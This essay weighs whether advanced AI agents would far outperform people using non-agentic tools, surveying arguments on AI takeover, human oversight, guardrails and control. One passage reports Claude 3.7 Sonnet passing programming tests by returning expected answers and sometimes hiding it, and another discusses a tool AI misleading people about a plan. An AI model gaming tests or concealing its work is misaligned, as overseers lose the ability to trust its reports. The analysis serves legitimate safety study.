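# Whether advanced AI agents would be radically superior to combinations of humans and non-agentic machines

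## What is being compared

An AI agent is a computer system that receives an objective, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. A non-agentic machine, or tool, answers or computes on request while a person decides what to do next. Examples include a pocket calculator and a chatbot that drafts a letter for somebody to read, correct and send. People who study the long-term risks of AI disagree about how much more an advanced agent could achieve than people with good tools. The question matters to them because it bears on the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future against people's will, suddenly or gradually. Many arguments for expecting a takeover include a comparison of power, usually between the agent and people who have no comparable technology.

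### The disputed step

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research project AI Impacts, sets out the standard argument and then argues against it. The argument is roughly as follows. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are valuable. Their goals will probably be terrible by human standards, because nobody has a reliable way to give a machine a good one. A group of such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through an extraordinary technology or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, as power and resources shift to the more intelligent party.

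Grace uses "superhuman" in a modest sense, to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A system could therefore satisfy the premise, which compares it with one person, and still fall far short of the conclusion, which is about everybody.

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, found the same step in the views of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk charity he was assessing for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In his paraphrase, the machine's superior intelligence will make it so much more powerful than humans that they cannot stop it from reshaping the world. He thought the argument as a whole skipped important steps.

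Grace has several objections to inferring that an AI smarter than a person could overpower humanity. Some concern how much can be gained from intelligence at all, for instance whether a task has headroom, the gap between present performance and the best possible. The objection discussed here concerns who is included on the human side of the comparison.

### Grace's moving target

Grace argues that an advanced agent should be compared with a person who has the best AI and other tools of the same date, because human-level capability changes as tools improve. For example, a picture-making agent built in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people continually have tool versions of whatever agents can do, agents need never have an overwhelming advantage at important tasks, though Grace adds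 that they might.

The condition about access matters because a developer could keep its best model to itself and run it only as an agent. Everyone else would then be in the position of the 2015 artist, no matter how good a tool the model could have been.

Grace's claim is about how much better agents would do than people with tools. If the gap is small, there is less pressure for power to pass to AI systems, and any loss of human control is slower and easier to counter by other means, such as subsidies for human involvement. She does not say that people with tools would do as well as agents, and she allows that even mildly more competent agents might out-compete people, though more slowly. At the end of the essay she still guesses that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

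She grants agents three advantages over a person with a tool:

1. An equivalent tool may not exist. Perhaps nobody can train a system to that level of ability without an agent emerging from the training.
2. Every step can serve the final goal. An agent has the goal available throughout the job, whereas a tool that handles one piece of it lacks that information and may return something that fits the whole badly.
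3. A built-in ability is smoother to use than an external one. A person who multiplies quickly in their head will do so more often than a person who has to get out a calculator.

Grace leaves open whether the missing tool or the shared goal matters much, but she is more definite that smoothness matters mainly for brief, fast, unimportant tasks. She guesses that good mental arithmetic gets people cheaper groceries but doesn't make them much better at large financial choices, because those are worth fetching a calculator for. So she pictures a world where agents have a substantial edge in rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while tool AI does most of the large one-off work, such as advanced science.

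Even on that picture, smoothness could matter a good deal. A struggle over control could easily be a fast-changing strategic situation, which is where smoothness would help an agent and where the harm could be greatest. The claim about science is also less secure than the calculator example suggests. A research project contains thousands of small choices, and a delay that is trivial once may not be trivial when repeated thousands of times. Some large tasks are probably more like one trip to the calculator, and others more like a year of grocery shopping.

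### Karnofsky's tool AI

The distinction between tools and agents is older than Grace's essay. *Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, where Karnofsky posted his critique, credits him with the term. The idea already appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of a phone call and several weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute.

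Karnofsky wanted to know why a computer that could work out the consequences of different actions should not simply report them. His model was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, choose another road or ignore the advice, and the program does not drive the car. He then sketched an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability or better across the board, on the same plan. Write D for the data, f(a, D) for the predicted outcome of an action a, and U for a score of how well that outcome matches what the user asked for. The program goes through the possible actions and keeps

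A = the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is greatest.

Its last line reports A. Swap that line for an instruction to execute A, and the tool has become an agent.

Karnofsky used the same structure in 2012. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent takes the action. Watson, the computer that played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work either way, since it could also display its top candidate answers with their scores and let a person give the answer. Karnofsky was interested in safety, and thought that an AGI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far less dangerous than an agent.

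In the 2011 exchange, Karnofsky also made a forecast about ability, which is closer to Grace's subject. He expected that in any given domain, a human-computer team would surpass human ability before a computer did so on its own. He was predicting only which would come first, so he would be right even if the computer overtook the team a week later. Grace's objection depends on the team staying close to the computer for much longer than that.

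Tallinn replied that a tool of this kind would be unstable because it could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could connect it to what he called a trivial "master" program, which would have a measurable goal, query the tool repeatedly and act on the answers. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool about which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion would probably be easy, but doubted that reasonable people would attempt it. He worried more about a human using the tool to gain control of the world.

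If Tallinn was right, an agent can be made by wrapping a short loop around a tool. Removing the loop from such an agent leaves an equivalent tool, so a tool version always exists, though people may not be given access to it. Any difference in ability then depends on whether the loop or a person is better at deciding what to ask the tool next and what to do with the answer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued against Karnofsky that agents would outperform tools in both action and intelligence.

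### One model in two roles

Tallinn's master program is now an ordinary product. A language model takes in text and produces text. The model is a tool when a person reads the output and decides what to do about it. A developer can also put the same model in a loop with software that runs some of the output as commands (a web search, a piece of code, a payment) and feeds the results back to the model until the job is finished. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) defines an agent as AI that autonomously uses tools to plan and perform tasks over an extended period, where "tools" means the software that the model operates. His example, taken from Hadfield and Koh, is an instruction to set up a web store with $100,000 of starting capital and earn $1,000,000.

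In 2022 Grace could cite GPT and DALL-E as systems that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about in the world. Later GPT models can run as agents, so whether a model is a tool now depends on how someone is using it.

Agency comes in degrees, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reviews different kinds and levels of it. Grace's scale runs from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. The comparison here requires only a system that can achieve an objective someone gives it. Grace notes that a non-agentic system might do almost the same cognitive labour, but a person would have to work out what the objective requires and ask for it. An agent automates this high-level strategising, and the gap between an agent and a person with tools is the value of that automation.

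Smoothness can seem to be worth a lot for jobs bigger than groceries, but the example in Jack Clark's *Import AI 441* (2026) compares a person using an older tool with a newer agent. Clark had tried for years to do a job with the help of Claude, and each time he ran into some friction and put it aside. Then Claude did the whole job in under an hour while he wrote an essay. It copied his website, downloaded the software, built a system for searching his writing and added an interface. By Clark's account, Claude had the separate skills a year earlier but could not chain them together, so the comparison has the same problem as the one with the artist of 2015. Clark also has a stake in the product, since he co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude.

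### Four arrangements

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish four ways of doing a task. Thomas Davenport's *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop* gives an everyday example, an AI agent that researches and plans a holiday, then books and pays for it. The times in the table are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Arrangement | Who decides the next step | Who carries it out | Time to book the holiday |
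|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The person | The person | 12 hours |
| Person with tools (a human-machine team) | The person | The person, using the machine's answers | 3 hours |
| Person with directed agents | The agents, under goals that the person sets | The agents, with the person reviewing results | 45 minutes |
| Agent alone | The agent | The agent | 15 minutes |

On these figures, the agent is 48 times as fast as the person alone, 12 times as fast as the person with tools and 3 times as fast as the person with directed agents. The agent and the holiday are the same in each comparison, so someone who quotes the 48 and someone who quotes the 3 may seem to disagree about AI even though they agree on every fact. If all four arrangements end in the same hotel at the same price, there is no gap in the quality of the holiday.

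Directed agents are hard to classify. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes a similar distinction, based on risk, between semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, and fully autonomous ones that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints. But the amount of control varies a great deal among semi-autonomous systems. A traveller who checks every flight an agent finds before paying is close to a person using tools, but if the traveller approves the flights without reading, the agent is more or less acting alone.

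Grace's objection is about non-agentic machines, so good results from people directing AI agents do not strictly support it. Those results might still matter in a conflict with hostile agents if the directed agents stayed loyal to the people directing them, whereas people using non-agentic tools would not need to rely on such loyalty.

### "Radically superior" and equal tools

An agent is radically superior if its advantage is large enough to decide a conflict or competition despite the other side's resources. A performance ratio alone cannot establish this. For example, two families may be trying to book a room at the same resort, and one has an agent that finishes in 15 minutes, 12 times as fast as the other family. If the resort has plenty of empty rooms, the extra speed makes no difference. If only one room is left, the faster family gets it, but being 3 times as fast would have been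 enough. If the slower family's cousin owns the resort, speed may not help at all. Judging whether an agent is radically superior therefore requires specifying the task, the opponent and the opponent's other resources.

Testing Grace's claim also requires an equal-tools comparison, in which the human side may use, as a tool, the same AI model that the agent runs on. The two sides then differ only in who decides the next step. To run such a test, Clark would have had to build his search system with the 2026 version of Claude answering his questions while he chose and carried out each step himself. A contest between an agent and unaided experts can show how capable the model is, but not how much of the agent's lead would remain if the experts had the model too.

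Pairing an AI with a person can work better than pairing it with a second copy of itself, even if the person is weaker overall, because the person has different faults. This holds as long as the person does some part of the job better than the AI and the improvement is worth the time it takes to consult them. A reader who commented on Grace's essay argued that if an AI is superior to a human, then two AIs are superior to a human paired with an AI. That follows if the partners' abilities simply add up, but often they do not. Tallinn remarked in 2011 that teams of people and machines were the most powerful optimisers of the day, and thought the main reason was that machines are different from humans.

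## Theoretical arguments that agents outperform people with tools

A person may be a useful partner for an AI today, but Gwern expects AI to improve until consulting a person is no longer worth the time. He argues that people who stick to tools will then lose to competitors who use agents.

### An agent can choose to act as a tool

Gwern's shortest argument, which he calls a trivial proof, is that agents are a superset of tools. An agent can decide to do nothing except answer questions, and it is then a tool. Where acting doesn't help, the agent can hold back and do as well as the tool. Where acting does help, the agent can do better. If T is the set of all the ways a tool can behave and A is the set of all the ways an agent can behave, then A contains T, and

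best performance in A ≥ best performance in T.

This inequality is about the best possible agent, which training may not find. Gwern allows for this by requiring that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are unhelpful, and a long enough future for the gains from its experiments to outweigh the losses. He also concedes that agents are harder to implement, can take much more computation to train, and may need more or less data. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore end up with an agent that is worse than the tool they could have built instead.

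The proof also compares the agent with a tool alone, whereas Grace compares it with a tool and a person, and people can act. Much the same proof implies that the best team should decide at least as well as the best agent if both run on the same model. A person who approves every suggestion unchanged gets exactly the agent's decisions, and can depart from them when they know better. But the person must know when not to override the machine, and approving suggestions takes time. Grace's comparison therefore depends on how much the person slows the machine down and how often they make its answers worse.

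### Speed and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the gain in speed when one part of a process gets faster. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if that part becomes instantaneous, the whole process can't become more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast.

Suppose a machine takes 1 minute to make a decision and a person takes 9 minutes to approve it. The person accounts for 90% of the time, so removing them makes the process ten times as fast, while making the machine's decision instant would only cut the total from ten minutes to nine. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, and he thinks no profitable firm could keep many people in that position. As the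 machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, until it may be worth replacing them with an AI that is worse in other respects.

The same law gives a very different result when human review takes up little of a long job. If a machine works for 1,000 hours and a person stops it ten times for a one-hour review, the job takes 1,010 hours, and removing the person saves about 1%. This is Grace's point about the calculator on a larger scale.

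But how much human review slows a task depends on how long the task takes the machine, and that can change. If a later machine does the same 1,000 hours of work in 10, and people still want ten hours of review, removing the person cuts the total time from 20 hours to 10. If the machine needs only 1 hour, removing the person makes the job eleven times as fast. So a task can be large and important by human standards and still take the machine little time. People could shorten their reviews to keep up, but each one-hour review already covers what used to be 100 hours of work. Human review adds little to the total time only where something else is slow, such as growing cells or pouring concrete.

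In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that people can oversee fast work without taking part in it. He distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring in automated AI research. Participants act inside the research loop and may delay it. Those who guide the research set objectives and assess results, while those who monitor it track, for example, how resources are allocated, and intervene if something looks unsafe. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so the research can continue without waiting for them.

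Drexler also expects the pressure for speed to vary with the kind of decision. Missile guidance and financial trading favour direct control by AI, but high-level strategy usually leaves people time to choose. He argues that AI systems able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A strategy that people choose slowly can still include very fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does.

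This is close to Grace's distinction between rapidly changing situations and large one-off tasks. However, people have to delegate the fast responses to machines in advance, and in Drexler's research loop the machines work through the steps without waiting for a person. The people in that loop are directing agents, or something close to agents. They may well remain competitive, but they would do so by giving up the step-by-step decisions that distinguish a person using tools from a person directing agents.

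### When a reviewer makes things worse

Gwern expects human reviewers to end up "correcting less than they screw up", so their review would not improve decisions enough to justify the delay. He thinks they lose their skills, like drivers who follow GPS directions. He says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and that it's unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. He also cites advanced chess, in which human players teamed up with chess programs and eventually began to make them lose games.

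An illustration with made-up numbers shows how this could happen even if the reviewer's skills never decline. Suppose a machine gets a fraction e of its answers wrong. A reviewer corrects a fraction c of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction f of the right ones. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The table is for a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly changes one in twenty of its correct answers (f = 0.05).

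| Machine's error rate | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 2% | 1% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but as the machine improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Review reduces the error rate only when e is greater than f/(c + f), which is about 9.1% here.

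A more cautious reviewer, who changed only one right answer in 200 to a wrong one, would continue to reduce errors until the machine's own error rate fell to about 1%. Reviewers could do this by overruling the machine only when they were very sure, or by checking only answers the machine had marked as doubtful.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight. In the bottom row, review removes one error per hundred answers and adds 4.9, so it is worthwhile if the errors it removes are more than 4.9 times as harmful as the ones it adds. For example, a pharmacist's review is probably worthwhile if it prevents a few fatal doses but delays a larger number of harmless prescriptions.

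However, c could fall as the machine gets better. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they use it more and come to trust it. He sees signs of this in the US drone programme, where he thinks operational pressure is slowly leading the human overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them. Realistic values of c and f can only come from experiments, and the values probably differ a lot between jobs.

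### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that agency makes a system more intelligent, even at answering questions. A learning system can benefit from choosing which data to study, how long to compute, how to design its successor and which experiments to run. He argues that a system can learn to make these choices with the same methods used for learning how to act in the world.

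A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. In a toy problem Gwern cites, choosing examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

In a simple case, a substance melts somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and each test shows only whether it is solid or liquid at one temperature. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten tests to find the melting point to within about a degree, while someone who tests temperatures at random needs on the order of a thousand.

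Sometimes a passive learner has almost nothing to learn from. Gwern gives the example of a collection of random robot-arm movements, which would probably include no successful grips because gripping something takes a long sequence of precise movements. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it.

He also points to YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and explained that the new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations.

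However, Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention, the mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input. Ordinary chatbots use attention, and they can still be tools. His examples are good evidence that systems benefit from making choices while they learn and compute, but weaker evidence that a system has to control what happens next in the world. In the melting example, a person could heat the sample to the ten temperatures the machine chose. An agent would save the time the person took, which matters a lot if each test is a simulation that lasts a millisecond, but hardly at all if each test takes a day.

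The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict existing data. This takes trillions of small adjustments, far too many for the model to take an action and wait for a reward each time. He described systems like GPT-3.5 as a predictor, which used 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that turned it into a useful chatbot.

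If Barak is right, an agent and a tool with the same predictor share most of their intelligence, which supports Grace's view. But his 99.9% is a share of computation, and the remaining 0.1% could have a disproportionate effect on whether a system can finish a long job. The figure also dates from the GPT-3.5 period, and it falls as developers put more of their computation into reinforcement learning.

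### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, meant to provide the benefits of choosing experiments without being an agent. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would be trained on a fixed objective, with no rewards for outcomes in the world. It would keep no memory between questions, because a lasting memory could help it form and pursue goals of its own.

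For scientific research, the system would first assign probabilities to competing theories. It would then propose experiments with a high expected information gain, which means their results would, on average, greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories each have a probability of 50%. An experiment gains 0 bits of information if both theories predict the same result, and 1 bit if they predict opposite results with certainty, because the result would then show which theory is right. People would run or simulate the experiment, add the result to the data and repeat the process.

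There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate network to propose promising ones, largely using imaginary experiments. The system would pick a candidate experiment, draw a relevant theory according to its probability, and draw a result that the theory makes likely. Another network would learn from many such cases to estimate how informative an experiment is, and its estimates would help train the network that proposes experiments.

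This is a good answer to Gwern's argument about experiments, because the machine chooses the experiments and people still decide whether to act. It doesn't establish that people with Scientist AI could keep up with agents in general. The proposal is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency. They also say that competition between companies and between countries favors more agentic systems, and that global coordination is the only solution.

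Scientist AI too would be fairly easy to convert into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's master program. Bengio and colleagues want technical, security and legal measures to prevent this.

They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action is harmful and block the action if the probability is too high. A guardrail could be much faster than a human reviewer, but it would still have its own values of c and f. Making it stricter would usually raise both, because it would block more harmful actions and more harmless ones. An agent with a guardrail is still an agent, so by suggesting this use they concede that people may want one.

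### Plans that turn a tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI that only makes plans might recommend turning itself into an agent. Armstrong imagines asking such a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the resources its controller has. Those resources include money, energy and social power, but also the AI itself, which may be more useful than any of the others. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. Less explicitly, the plan could turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

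A reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent with a lasting goal, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply in the same discussion was that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, but the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

That answer seems right, but Armstrong's argument assumes that agents are better, so it isn't separate evidence that they are. A good planner would have no reason to recommend converting the tool into an agent if a person with the tool could do the job equally well. If an agent would do far better, the recommendation is accurate, and a person who refuses it for safety gives up the better performance. The argument is more useful as a reason to doubt that people would stay with tools once agents were much better.

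Armstrong adds that, depending on its programming, the tool might mislead people about what the plan involves. Drexler's partial answer is to score advice by how well things would go if the client followed it. Suppose the client has a 20% chance of following plan A, which would be worth 100, and a 90% chance of following plan B, which would be worth 60. An adviser that maximises actual results will recommend B, because its expected value is 54 and A's is only 20, and it has a reason to exaggerate whatever makes a plan more persuasive. An adviser that assumes the client will follow the plan will recommend A, and being persuasive won't raise its score. Drexler admits that competition may still favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good.

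### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argues more broadly that there is little practical reason to want a general-purpose agent. He describes a future of comprehensive AI services, in which many systems do bounded jobs like translating a text, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. One service develops new services and another coordinates the rest, so the whole collection is as general as an AGI agent would be. An agent would have to perform the same functions internally. In Drexler's view, combining them in one agent makes the system look simpler but doesn't remove any of the work.

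Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. One part of the system discusses the project with the client, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates designs, simulates them and scores them. Developers can test the parts separately and have independent systems criticise the results. No part is assigned a goal to pursue in the wider world. He also argues that human oversight adds value here, because designing something for people includes finding out what they want. An agent that skipped the conversation would finish sooner but might design the wrong thing.

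Grace's worry that a tool working on one piece of a job lacks information about the final goal applies to this arrangement. The specifications passed from one part to the next have to include enough of the client's purpose, which is probably easier for a bridge than for a political campaign. Drexler also mentions the criticism that so many specialised systems could be expensive to develop. He replies that developers already build broad systems from narrower components, such as the separate vision and planning components of a self-driving car. This reply is less convincing now that one language model can do many jobs that once needed separate systems, though it can still do each of them as a bounded service.

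Drexler's services can be agents as long as their tasks are bounded, so he isn't arguing specifically for non-agentic machines. He concedes that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He thinks somebody will probably build them unless others actively prevent it.

### Whether people would want the agent

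Gwern thinks people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather get to the destination without driving than get good directions from Google Maps. Gwern therefore expects buyers to prefer agents unless they're considerably worse, although he accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow adoption.

Grace doubts the preference would be so strong if agents were only mildly more competent, because employers have reason not to trust them. An agent with slightly wrong goals does the job less well. Even an agent with the right goals is less useful if nobody can verify them, because the employer has to allow for the chance that its goals are wrong. She also suggests that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

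A company may choose an agent over a person with tools because other people would bear part of the losses the agent might cause. In a made-up example, an agent would earn a company $1.2 million a year, and a person with tools would earn it $1 million. If the company sees a 5% chance that the agent will cause a loss of $5 million, the agent's expected value is $950,000, so the company chooses the person. But if $4 million of that loss would fall on other people, the company may count only its own $1 million. The agent is then worth $1.15 million to the company, so it chooses the agent. More generally, Grace guesses that the market will settle on more agency than is good for society, though not necessarily on a very high degree of it.

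Lack of trust reduces the demand for agents without making them less capable. Grace presents this as only one more force against agents, and accepts that they might be useful enough for employers to take the risk. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives reasons to expect that employers will. AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited. Training may also push AIs towards agency whatever the developers intend, since AIs tend to become more driven and more like agents as they become more effective.

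One of the website's examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. According to users, it sometimes hid what it had done. An employer who learned this would have a good reason to hire a programmer instead, but if the programmer used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the employer would be relying on the programmer to notice the cheating.

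## Theoretical limits on what greater intelligence can gain

No agent can do a job better than the best possible way of doing it, even if it never cheats and never waits for a reviewer. If people with tools are already close to that limit, a more intelligent agent can do only slightly better.

### Headroom

Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance, but she considers the question open, and the amount of room clearly varies by task.

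Some tasks leave little or no room for greater intelligence to improve results. In noughts and crosses, a careful player never loses, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable can at best draw against one. Forks can still be improved a little, but people have already gained most of the possible benefit. If forks are 95% as good as they can be, a machine might improve them more than twice as fast as human designers do, but the perfect fork would be only about 5% better than today's.

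A task can also be so hard that extra ability makes little difference. Someone who can find the shortest route through 20 towns by checking every possible order could handle only 24 towns with a million times as much computing power. Some problems have proven limits of roughly this kind. But in practice, limits on exact answers often matter less than they seem to. Cleverer methods find very good routes through thousands of towns, and a delivery company doesn't need the perfect one.

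Grace expects much more room for improvement where people use inefficient methods. Before calculators, someone could perhaps have predicted that machines would be far better at arithmetic, because humans can keep only a few digits in their heads and storing digits isn't inherently hard. She suspects people often think about one subject with mental machinery meant for another. When she thinks about macroeconomics, for example, she seems to use her intuitions about water.

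Greater intelligence could also gain a lot where finishing sooner is valuable and thinking takes up most of the time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend two years thinking and eight waiting for trials. Instant thinking would cut development to eight years, and perhaps a bit less if it helped researchers choose drugs that were less likely to fail. A proof that takes a mathematician ten years of thought might take an afternoon. Grace therefore imagines a brief golden age of science, after which progress is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she doesn't think medicine is one of them.

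Contests are harder to classify. More skill keeps helping as long as the opponent keeps competing, so a machine could gain a large advantage over humans. But the total winnings are limited, and if both sides of a lawsuit hire a brilliant virtual lawyer, the result may be much the same as before. A contest can also reach a point where more skill no longer helps, as noughts and crosses does, and top-level correspondence chess, in which players may consult computers, now ends mostly in draws.

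How far agents could surpass people with tools depends on how much room for improvement those people still have, and better tools reduce it. Unaided people have a lot of room to improve at long multiplication, for example, but anyone with a calculator can do it almost perfectly. So an agent that far outperforms unaided people may not far outperform people with tools. If little room is left, the gap in quality must be small, though the agent could still be faster or cheaper.

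### How chaos limits prediction

Grace also mentions tasks that lack headroom because they are too complex, such as forecasting the weather. The weather is chaotic, which means small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so every forecast begins with a small error that eventually ruins it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error doubles every two days. An error of size e will have grown after t days to e × 2^(t/2). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size L, it stays useful for

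T = 2 × log₂(L/e) days.

The length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Adding another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement. To extend a 20-day forecast to a full year, the forecaster would have to measure about 10^52 times as precisely, which no intelligence could do.

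The limit is even tighter if small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose the error's last doubling before the forecast fails takes two days, the one before it takes one day, the one before that half a day, and so on. The total is less than four days, however small the initial error.

But a few more days of foresight could be very valuable. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay, which applies this argument to long-range planning, pointed out that an army that could forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might have a major advantage. A slightly better forecast of share prices could make somebody very rich. So even if chaos prevents an agent from predicting far ahead, the agent can still have a decisive lead if its opponent predicts less far and the outcome depends on that difference.

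Some distant events are also easy to predict. Astronomers can say roughly how many billions of years the Sun has left, and anyone can predict that January will be colder than July in Stockholm. Another reader argued that chaos theory applies best to systems that keep returning to the same range of states, whereas economic growth and technology have long moved in one direction. The reply was that such trends are usually simple, so a person using a simple rule can predict them about as well as a superintelligence can. That is plausible for the growth of a whole economy, but less so for which technology will work next, where an expert often knows much more than the trend line shows.

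Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* extends the argument about complexity to biology. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. But they also argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution, and that engineers likewise can't predict what will grow inside an AI during training. The reviewer replies that if some systems are that complex, a superintelligence will have to do experiments like everyone else, and experiments are slow and often fail.

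This is a good reason to doubt the one-week estimate, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would need to understand living things completely before it could use them. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and engineers built ChatGPT without understanding its inner workings. A designer needs to find only one thing that works, which is easier than predicting everything that could happen. The benefit of greater intelligence depends on how many experiments it makes unnecessary, and on whether the rest are run on a computer or in a field.

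### An all-AI firm and a firm with a human chief executive

Companies and countries are probably even harder to forecast than the weather, because they consist of people who react to one another. Barak and Edelman centred their 2022 case against AI takeover on this difficulty in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI systems will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields. But like Grace, they doubt that an AI trying to take over would have an overwhelming advantage over future humans who have their own AI.

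In one thought experiment, two firms compete. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have superhuman engineering, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only if an AI is much better at running a company than a human with AI advisers.

Their argument depends on distinguishing short-term from long-term goals. They say a system has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past behaviour is that it was trying to achieve that goal. Winning a game of chess, writing software that meets a specification and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals. So is designing a bridge, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company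 has tried it. Taking over the world would be another, since it might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

Barak and Edelman note that their short-term AI includes much more than tool AI. It can drive a car or trade shares, so much of it is agentic in the sense used here. The human chief executive in their example is therefore directing agents with limited jobs. If Barak and Edelman are right, a person with such agents can compete with a general agent. This is a weaker conclusion than Grace's suggestion about people with non-agentic machines.

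They argue that for humans to lose control, somebody must build a powerful AI with long-term goals, and such AIs must also be the only powerful ones in several key domains, so that any company or country using just short-term AI is at a severe disadvantage. They dispute the second condition.

#### The adviser and the chief executive

They compare two ways of using AI at the top of a firm. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and may recommend one, explaining it in terms of something people can measure. For instance, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand this, decide, and later check whether market share went up.

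Barak and Edelman argue that an AI chief executive would follow a long strategy whose individual steps needn't show measurable progress. They compare this with a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The only explanation for the sacrifice might be a tree of possible moves and replies too large for anyone to read. The firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so, given how much people disagree even about the merits of human chief executives.

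More importantly, they doubt that such strategies would be worth much. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, but in business, unexpected events keep making the later branches of the tree irrelevant. They don't rule out that an AI could have a superhuman gut feeling it couldn't explain, but they saw no evidence for this in the successes of deep learning. They add that a great chief executive's gut feeling is often about which measure to care about, such as market share or short-term profit, and people can then pursue that measure in the ordinary way.

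#### Diminishing returns with distance

They claim that, in general, greater skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the prediction horizon gets longer. At first, predicting further ahead takes more skill and data. Eventually the outcome becomes so uncertain that the best method does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or impossibly hard and work on those in between, where effort helps.

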